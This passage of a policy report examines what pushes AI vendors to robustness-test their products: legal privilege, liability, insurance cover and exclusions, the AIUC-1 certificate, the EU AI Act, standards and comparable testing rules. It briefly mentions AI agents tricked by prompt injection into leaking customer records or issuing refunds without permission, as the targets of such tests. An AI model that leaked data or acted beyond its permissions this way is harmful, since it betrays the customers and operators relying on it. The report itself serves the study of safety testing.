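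Legal privilege gives test results only limited protection from disclosure. In the United States, it covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither rule covers the underlying facts, so an engineer may still have to testify that an AI agent leaked records during a test. In England, a report by an outside tester is usually protected only if its main purpose was to prepare for litigation that the company already expected.

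In 2020, an American court ordered Capital One to hand over a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons. A routine test before a launch has an even clearer business purpose, so hiring the testers through a law firm probably won't keep the results secret. A company that wants to use a report to prove it was careful will generally have to give up legal privilege over it anyway.

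Avoiding tests also carries a legal risk. In a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand's court held the tugs' owner responsible because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise reject an AI vendor's defense that its competitors don't test either.

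The claimant would still have to show that testing would have prevented the harm. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not, so the 70% detection rate in the worked example would probably be enough. If a reasonable test would have found only 40% of such flaws, the vendor could argue that testing probably wouldn't have prevented the incident.

### Silent cover

Even when a company is clearly liable, its insurer may pay. Many policies neither mention nor exclude AI, and insurers call any protection such policies give against AI losses "silent cover". According to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), employment practices insurance may cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool, and cyber or general liability insurance may cover some privacy claims. Jones Day is a law firm that advises policyholders, so it has some interest in reading these policies generously.

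Silent cover weakens the case for testing because the insurer hasn't priced the AI risk, so the company pays the same premium whether or not it tests. In the worked example, an incident costs the company $500,000. If a policy covers all but $100,000 of that, a known flaw with a 40% chance of causing an incident costs the company $40,000 on average, which is less than the $50,000 repair. The company would save money by leaving the flaw in place, even if it had learned of the flaw for free, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer may reduce this effect by refusing claims over dangers the company knew about, but that gives the company another reason not to test.

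*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a widely quoted estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup that certifies and insures AI agents, led the report and benefits if businesses distrust their existing policies. Some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* credits a similar figure to the insurance broker Aon, but Aon's staff helped write the AIUC report, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

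Whether insurers check what their customers do matters more than the exact percentage, and most seem not to check. Allen cites a survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, whose organisers warned that most answers rested on opinions because insurers collect little data on how customers use AI.

A company also can't count on silent cover. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction. The claims weren't about AI, but the ruling shows that a company can learn what its policy covers only after someone sues.

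### The 2026 exclusion forms

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for much of the American insurance industry, introduced three optional forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains what each form excludes:

| Form | Claims it excludes when they arise from generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury |
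| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, so either of the first two forms could leave a company without cover for a claim like Wolf River's. The forms matter less to the vendor of an email agent, because cyber and professional liability insurance are more relevant to losses from leaked records than general liability insurance is.

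Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleges that AI was used.

The number of exclusions in use is harder to determine. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. According to Allen, regulators approve more than 80% of insurers' requests to remove AI coverage from existing policies. But an insurer may never use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to apply its own.

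An exclusion leaves the company to pay for an incident itself, which should make testing more attractive. However, the standard forms apply whether or not the company has tested, so even an excellent result doesn't restore the cover. The company may also overlook the exclusion because, according to AI Central, it arrives as an attachment to a renewed policy. A startup with $300,000 in the bank has another reason not to respond, because it can't lose much more than that, however large the claim.

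Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions and says it will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Its chief executive, John Doyle, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If he is right, many insurers are excluding AI because of claims they expect in the future, and a vendor's good safety record may not change their minds.

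### Policies that depend on testing

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base these policies on simulations that measure how likely the system is to make errors. A vendor that wants such a policy may therefore have to agree to a test of its system.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered a policy covering the performance of AI systems, called aiSure, since 2018. According to Allen, Munich Re and the customer agree on a target for a particular system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system performs worse. The limit can reach $50 million. Such a policy requires a metric, a threshold and a way to measure the result, all of which a robustness test also requires.

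A serious attack can leave an AI agent's average error rate almost unchanged. For example, an agent that handles 100,000 enquiries might leak one customer's record. An insurance policy that pays only when the average gets worse might pay nothing for that leak, so the insurer would have little reason to ask for adversarial testing.

Armilla, a Canadian firm, sells AI liability policies on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's market. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, lists algorithmic errors, drift and false statements by generative AI among the risks covered. Armilla offers up to $25 million per insured company but no more than $5 million per model. It also tells vendors that their customers want proof of insurance before signing. If that becomes common, a vendor may accept a test to win a sale.

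AIUC sells insurance policies of up to $50 million and requires its own certificate, AIUC-1, for coverage. The voice-software company ElevenLabs became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Buyers need to read the definitions in these policies carefully. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a model the company has declared, and only for its declared purpose. A company that switches models could therefore be uninsured unless it tells the insurer, which might then ask for a new test. Bloomberg Law also reports that other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the company can't explain. That exclusion could rule out most products built on large language models.

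The insurer AXA XL covers some generative AI risks for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for users of services such as ChatGPT. This limit makes sense for AXA XL because it can inspect a customer's own model more easily. As a result, companies may find it harder to insure their use of a model when they have less access to it.

### What the AIUC-1 certificate tests

AIUC published the July 2026 text of its standard with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard covers many subjects besides testing, including data storage, access rights and plans for handling failures. Its recurring tests are as follows:

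| Requirement | What testers examine | Minimum frequency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B001 | Attacks such as prompt injection and attempts to bypass safeguards | Quarterly |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as high-risk advice, bias or deception | Every 3 months |
| C011 | Answers outside the product's intended scope | Every 3 months |
| C012 | Other high-risk outputs that the company has identified | Every 3 months |
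| D002 | False statements that the system presents as fact | Every 3 months |
| D004 | Unauthorised use of tools and access to restricted information | Every 3 months |

The standard also calls for internal tests before significant changes to the product. B001 requires companies to assign people to fix what the testers find and to set deadlines for the fixes. These requirements are more demanding than a single test before launch. If the vendor of the customer-service agent followed them, testers would attack the agent at least four times a year and check whether it could issue a refund without permission.

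However, none of the six requirements sets a maximum failure rate, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the agent leaked data in one in 1,000 attacks or one in 20. The requirements also focus on attacks and bad outputs, and don't specifically mention natural changes such as poor scans or mixed languages.

External auditors check the company's controls once a year, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*).

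Zeltser also objects that the vendor chooses its own auditor and decides which agent and data flows the certificate covers. Another objection is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warns that relying on a few assurance providers could give many companies the same false confidence.

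### How an insurer could make testing worthwhile

Insurers can require a test, charge less to companies that pass, or refuse to insure those that won't take one. They can also set deductibles and monitor customers after the policy begins. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these tools reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout works at AIUC but says the company didn't fund the research.

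A premium discount may not cover the cost of testing, as the worked example shows. If the company is liable only for its own $500,000 loss, the test reduces the insurer's expected payments from $60,000 to $18,000. Even if the insurer passed on the whole $42,000 saving, the discount would be less than the $70,500 the company spends on the test and expected repairs. If the company were liable for the full $2 million, the insurer's saving would be $168,000, and a discount of that size would easily pay for the test and repairs.

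An insurer mostly passes on the incentive that liability already creates. It can add to that incentive when a startup couldn't pay a large claim on its own, or when executives are too optimistic about their product. An insurer may also be able to run a standard test more cheaply than the vendor could buy one, and then even the $42,000 discount might be enough to justify testing.

Demand for AI cover looks strong, but the extra premiums may not pay for much testing. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. For a company with a $50,000 premium, 10% is $5,000, which is too little for an insurer to buy a thorough test.

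Trout concludes that insurance can do much more to make companies careful about catastrophes that harm outsiders than about small risks or accidents involving their own customers, where customers and courts already put some pressure on them. This is a good argument for insuring the developers of the most powerful models, but it suggests that insurers will do less to make an ordinary vendor test its chatbot.

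### The record of cyber insurance

Supporters of AI insurance often point to cyber insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, says cyber insurers send applicants long questionnaires, require certain protections and charge well-prepared companies less. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers' caution with helping to spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

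Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, academics who studied the same market, are much more critical. As Allen summarises their work, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

Both accounts could be right. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which is cheap, but will find it much harder to check whether the company responds well to warnings or trains its staff properly. Similarly, an insurer can easily ask for a recent robustness test report but needs an expert to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. If AI insurers compete as cyber insurers did, many may settle for asking whether a test took place.

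The market also took about 20 years to grow from niche policies in the late 1990s to a common type of insurance. Vendors deciding whether to test this year's agents can't wait that long.

### Correlated losses and thin claims data

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It expects to pay $10 million, and if the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is less than 1 in 500. If all the customers use the same AI model and a single flaw would cause all their losses at once, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

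Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central. He was more worried about a mistake by one AI provider that leads to thousands of claims. A robustness test of one vendor's product does little to reduce this risk unless it leads the vendor to limit what the agent can do when the model fails. Even a vendor with an excellent test report may therefore face a low coverage limit or a high premium.

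Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Allen illustrates the problem with losses ranging from Air Canada's 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but he exaggerates the difficulty by describing them as results of the same kind of failure. The settlement concerned copyright, another example was a fraud in which criminals used fake video, and the $110 million he gives for Google is the amount Wolf River is seeking. An insurer that separated these cases would find a narrower range for each type of loss, though it would have even fewer examples of each.

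RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that false or misleading information dominates recorded AI incidents, while American lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. A robustness test can reveal false answers, but not whether a developer had permission to use its training data. If insurers set prices mainly from lawsuits, they may offer vendors little discount for testing.

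*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers use performance tests to make up for the lack of past claims. Tests would help by estimating how often attacks succeed, but insurers would still have to estimate how many attacks will happen and how much each success will cost. If 2% of attacks on an agent succeed, for example, an insurer should expect one success in 50 attempts and 200 in 10,000.

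### The CSIS proposals

Allen makes four proposals for American policymakers. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the central idea in the fourth, funded the work.

The first is a national database of AI incidents. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, and would receive some legal protection in return. Reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be mandatory. Insurers could use the data to estimate how often products fail. Schwarcz and Wolff also want standardised reporting, but they would make it compulsory. Allen argues that AI incident reports mostly wouldn't help attackers. That seems right for a report of a chatbot inventing a fare rule, but a detailed report of a successful prompt injection could show others how to repeat it.

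He also wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and to make insurers declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring a similar declaration for cyber risks in 2019. An AI declaration would probably reduce silent cover, and companies that discovered a gap in their cover might buy an AI policy that requires testing. Some insurers would respond by adding exclusions, as they did after the Lloyd's rule.

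The third proposal is a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on American nuclear insurance. Developers or their insurers would pay first, then an industry fund, then the government. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the existing American backstop for terrorism works in practice as a subsidy and may encourage carelessness. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, doubt that AI is as hard to insure as Allen fears, since existing policies pay some claims. Allen replies that if they are right, the government would never have to pay. But even a backstop that never pays can affect behaviour, because insurers may ask fewer questions when they know the government will cover the largest losses.

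The fourth proposal would affect an ordinary vendor's decision the most. States or the federal government would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and a vendor that passed would have a stronger position in court. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bill in Ohio goes further by having courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the harms the verification covers, unless the claimant has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier.

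This would give vendors a strong reason to get verified, but people harmed by a flaw the verifier missed would usually bear the loss themselves. In the worked example, that loss averages $54,000. Vendors would also have little reason to pay for a more thorough test than the verifier requires.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, and look for lenient ones. Allen answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio texts bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still depend on repeat business. Connecticut's law requires the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The evaluation would be most useful if it also recorded how often each verifier failed a product and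 how many verified products later caused harm.

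## Laws and standards that require testing

A law can make testing mandatory, whereas a vendor can turn down an insurance policy that comes with a test, and verification schemes like Connecticut's are voluntary. However, most AI rules let the vendor decide what counts as a pass, and a vendor can satisfy some of them without running a test.

For a vendor of CV-sorting software, a rule about results might require the software to give at least 95% of applicants the same rating after a tester adds typing errors to their CVs. A rule about testing might require the vendor to run that test but set no pass mark. A rule about process would require a written procedure for choosing tests, and a rule about documents would require a file describing whatever the vendor did. A vendor that had never tested its software could comply with the document rule by recording that it had done no testing.

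Almost no AI rule specifies the test result a product must achieve. Regulators can set one exhaust limit for every new car of a given type, but a sensible pass mark for CV software doesn't help them choose one for a surgical robot. Few companies in BCG's survey named regulators as the main check on their AI, perhaps partly because firm requirements to test are rare or don't apply yet.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

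Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. Some are stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Others are built into products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples of stand-alone systems, and robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI built into a product.

The customer-service agent from the earlier examples answers questions and issues refunds, so it almost certainly isn't high-risk, even if it leaks records easily. EU data protection law does apply to it, and requires companies handling personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. The law doesn't mention prompt injection or set a pass mark.

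In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the vendor's intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, and a high-risk system stays in that category even if a person checks its output. The guidelines treat several AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting its product into parts that look harmless.

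An AI system used in a product can be classified as high-risk if its failure would be dangerous. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. A malfunction could produce carbon monoxide, even though the vendor may think of the software as a way to save energy.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It uses "robustness" for resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and "cybersecurity" for resilience to attackers, so robustness testing in the broad sense falls under both. It contains no numbers, but the Commission is supposed to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

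Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, requires vendors to test a high-risk system before they sell it, against metrics and thresholds that they choose in advance. One vendor of software that rates CVs could decide that 90% of ratings must stay the same when a few typing errors are added, and a competitor could settle for 70%, as long as each can argue that its figure suits the product's purpose.

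*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is more explicit about attacks because it requires the developers of those models to carry out and document adversarial testing. A vendor that builds CV software on such a model still has to test its own product.

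### What vendors and deployers each owe

The vendor has to meet Article 15, run the tests and keep the technical documentation. Under Article 13, it must also give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, the level of robustness and cybersecurity it was tested for, and any known circumstances that could affect that level. These instructions could help buyers a good deal, because they currently have trouble finding such information.

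An employer that uses the CV software has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and report serious problems. It doesn't have to test robustness, even if its applicants write in a dialect that the vendor never considered. The Act makes the vendor responsible for building and testing a robust system, although Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, lists deployers among those the article applies to. A deployer takes on the vendor's duties if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it.

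Vendors of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only Annex III uses for which the Act can require an outside assessor. The Act therefore does not require a company selling CV software or credit scores to hire a third-party tester. Even a biometric vendor may assess itself if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards with special legal status. For AI inside a product, the procedure depends on that product's safety law.

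A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. The European Union has now extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

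In the original worked example, testing leaves the company $28,500 worse off. If the CV vendor has the same costs, and a euro is worth about a dollar, the vendor would choose to test if it saw at least a 5% chance that skipping the test would lead to a €600,000 fine. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. With a fine of €60,000, the chance would have to be almost 50%. An authority can also order a vendor to take its system off the market, which would threaten a company that depends on one product more than a fine would.

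### The delay

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending regulation attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen denied that it was backing down. She said companies needed the supporting documents before the rules took effect, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

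The Commission had wanted to link the start of the rules to the readiness of those documents. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text set fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but the standards may not be ready by then, which is what caused the first delay.

The change became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. By then, vendors that had prepared on time had already paid for most of their testing, an expense avoided by those that had bet on a delay. Managers who remember this may bet on another delay in 2027.

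Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies not to slow their testing and documentation, though law firms earn money from compliance work. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time.

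Whether a company should test early depends on the chance that it will have to repeat the test. Suppose the CV vendor already sells its software and could buy the $60,000 test now or in a year, just before the deadline. Using the figures from the worked example, testing now would avoid $42,000 in expected incident costs over that year, and the vendor would have to fix any flaw in either case. If there is a 50% chance that a new standard will require it to buy the whole test again, testing early adds $30,000 in expected costs and is still worthwhile. Waiting is cheaper if the chance of a repeat is above 70%. Vendors can't estimate that chance well until they know what the standard will require.

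Some vendors may not have to comply for years, because the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Union, one lawful sale before the deadline extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

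This exemption gives vendors a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028. It may also discourage improvements. If replacing an old language model with a more robust one counts as a significant change, vendors can avoid the compliance process by keeping the old model. Vendors also have an incentive to describe each update as minor.

### The missing robustness standard

Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then have to prove that the system doesn't comply. This helps vendors when the law requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, because they no longer have to guess what a regulator will consider appropriate. However, if the standard required only weak testing, a vendor that did no more than that would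 still get the presumption.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver these standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. The organisations missed all three dates.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish their delayed AI standards by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public consultation could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine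 consensus.

CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. It covers how a vendor organises its work. The other standards are still under development, according to the European Parliament page.

The robustness standard seems to be among the furthest behind. Until early 2026, robustness and accuracy shared a draft, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards body, ISS, closed its comment period on that draft on 6 January 2026 (*prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*). By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, listed prEN 18229-2 as a draft on transparency and included no part on robustness.

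Robustness now has a new number in the AI trustworthiness series of standards. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists it as Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026, and lists accuracy separately as Part 4. Companies can easily miss this change because AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, still directs readers to the old number, prEN 18229-2.

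Vendors therefore have no robustness threshold to adopt, and they may not have one by the deadline. EN 18286 took about nine months from public consultation to publication. If the robustness part takes as long, its drafters will have to release it for comment by about March 2027 to publish it before December, and the Commission will still have to review it.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is much further along. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date. The draft defines prompt injection, both direct and hidden in documents. Its testing chapter covers adversarial tests, red teaming, how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, and which events in a product's life should trigger a test.

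The draft also has a clause on acceptance criteria and is meant to include objective criteria for judging whether a measure works. But the clause shares one page with parts of four others, which is hardly enough room for numerical limits on every kind of high-risk system. According to the introduction, the right level of security depends on the system's purpose and circumstances, and vendors may use alternative measures if they can justify them. Vendors will probably still set their own limits, though they may have to explain them in more detail.

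### International standards and the NIST framework

The European Commission says that the goals and definitions of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. Some companies may hope to rely on an existing international standard, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the best known because vendors can show customers a certificate for it.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. According to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), the first part gives background on existing methods. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the second part, which covers formal methods. These use mathematics to prove a property instead of sampling inputs. A proof might show, for example, that no change in brightness of up to 5% can alter an image classifier's answer. Such proofs are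 hard to produce for large models, and it is hard to define mathematically every way someone could rephrase an email. The third part, a draft described in ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, covers statistical tests. These apply to more products but can miss rare failures.

In the United States, the usual reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", a company should evaluate and document whether its system is reliable, safe, secure and resilient. The framework is voluntary, and each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

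| Document | What it asks for | What a certificate proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and a documented approach to checking AI systems | An auditor found this management system in place in the part of the company under review |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for assessing neural networks, with no general pass mark | Little by itself, since a result depends on the property and the limits that the tester chose |
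| NIST framework | Identifying, measuring and managing risks, including security and resilience | NIST doesn't certify companies, so a claim to follow the framework is the company's own |

Unlike the AIUC-1 certificate, none of the three requires regular test attacks on the product. They can still lead to testing, for example when a manager has to complete the "measure" part of the NIST framework and finds that no measurements exist.

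US states can also give the NIST framework legal weight. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review if the company substantially follows the framework. The law covers only a short list of harmful uses, such as intentional discrimination, so few vendors will buy a robustness test because of it. But by rewarding companies that look for violations, it weakens the fear that a test report will only help the other side in court.

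### Banks and medical devices

American banks have had to validate their models for much longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator, the OCC, issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for validation by people independent of the model's developers. Banks were to examine how a model behaved over a range of inputs, including extreme ones, and to compare its forecasts with what later happened. This is close to robustness testing for natural changes. The guidance applied to models that banks bought as well as those they built.

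In April 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of independent validation but excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a large bank's credit model but not an agent that reads customers' emails. The guidance also says that supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices.

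Medical devices have stricter rules. Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality requirements for manufacturers on the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must validate a device's design under a written plan that includes acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, a statistical justification for the sample size. Manufacturers choose the criteria themselves, as they do under the AI Act, but the FDA reviews most AI devices before they go on sale. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also show that they have processes to keep the devices secure.

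A manufacturer can send the FDA a plan that describes the changes it expects to make to its model, how it will test each one and what result each change must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This gives the manufacturer a reason to agree on retests in advance, whereas the AI Act's exemption for older systems gives it a reason to avoid updates.

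Even a review before sale doesn't guarantee thorough evidence. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, or 43%. Manufacturers may have given the FDA data that they never published. The FDA also authorises many devices because they closely resemble older ones, which can reduce the need for new clinical studies.

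### Local Law 144 in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 mandates testing but is easy to avoid. The law, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

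Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance*. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tool was exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers assess that themselves.

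An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that many of the companies that stayed silent were not complying with the law. It examined the city department that enforces the law, which relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one possible violation. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

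The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so a year of violations could cost almost $550,000, but an employer that expects no one to check can ignore that figure. Enforcement that relies on complaints works especially badly here because rejected applicants rarely know that software assessed them.

The law concerns bias, and employers might react differently to a rule on robustness. For example, an unfavourable bias audit exposes employers to discrimination claims, which gives them an unusually strong reason to keep it private. But a vendor could avoid a robustness test in the same ways.

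### Penetration tests for card payments

Card networks require companies that handle card payments to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Its full requirements include a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. The tester can be an employee but must be independent of the systems being tested. If the test reveals an exploitable weakness, the company must fix it and test again.

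The standard is a contractual requirement, although some American states refer to it in their laws. Card networks can charge a shop's bank if the shop fails to comply, so the bank has a reason to ask for proof of compliance. The bank can pass these penalties on to the shop and, in the worst case, stop processing the shop's card payments.

Even so, many organisations don't fully comply. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that 27.9% of the organisations it covered in 2019 met every requirement at an interim check, and 51.9% met the one on testing security systems. An organisation could fail that requirement by missing a quarterly scan, so the share with a penetration test was probably higher. The organisations had also hired assessors, so they were unusually diligent. The comparison with New York's 5% is therefore rough, but the gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real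 difference between the two rules.

Many shops have avoided falling under the rule. For example, an online shop that outsources all its card handling to a payment company usually doesn't need its own penetration test. This is a good outcome because the shop no longer holds data worth stealing. A testing mandate for AI agents might similarly lead a vendor to remove an agent's access to customer records to avoid testing it.

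### Why one rule works better than another

| | Local Law 144 | Payment-card rules | EU AI Act, high-risk rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Employers whose tool has enough influence on decisions, in their own judgement | Companies that store, process or transmit card data | Listed uses and regulated products |
| Who must act | The employer, though the vendor often has the data | The company handling the cards | Mainly the vendor |
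| What counts as a pass | Nothing, since any ratio is allowed | No exploitable weakness left after a retest | Thresholds that the vendor sets |
| Who checks | The city, mostly after complaints | Banks, at regular intervals | National authorities |

The New York and payment-card rules differ in every row, so comparing them can't show how much each feature contributes. Enforcement probably matters most, because a bank that asks for evidence every year will find a missing test without waiting for a victim to complain. The card rules' clear scope also helps. A company knows whether it takes card payments, whereas an employer can argue for months about how much a tool influences its decisions.

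Under the EU's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect how a system is classified, which closes one of New York's loopholes. The AI Act also places the duty on the vendor, which has the data and can change the product. The Act is weaker on the other two points because vendors set their own thresholds and mostly assess themselves. Its effect will therefore depend heavily on how often national authorities ask to see the test results.

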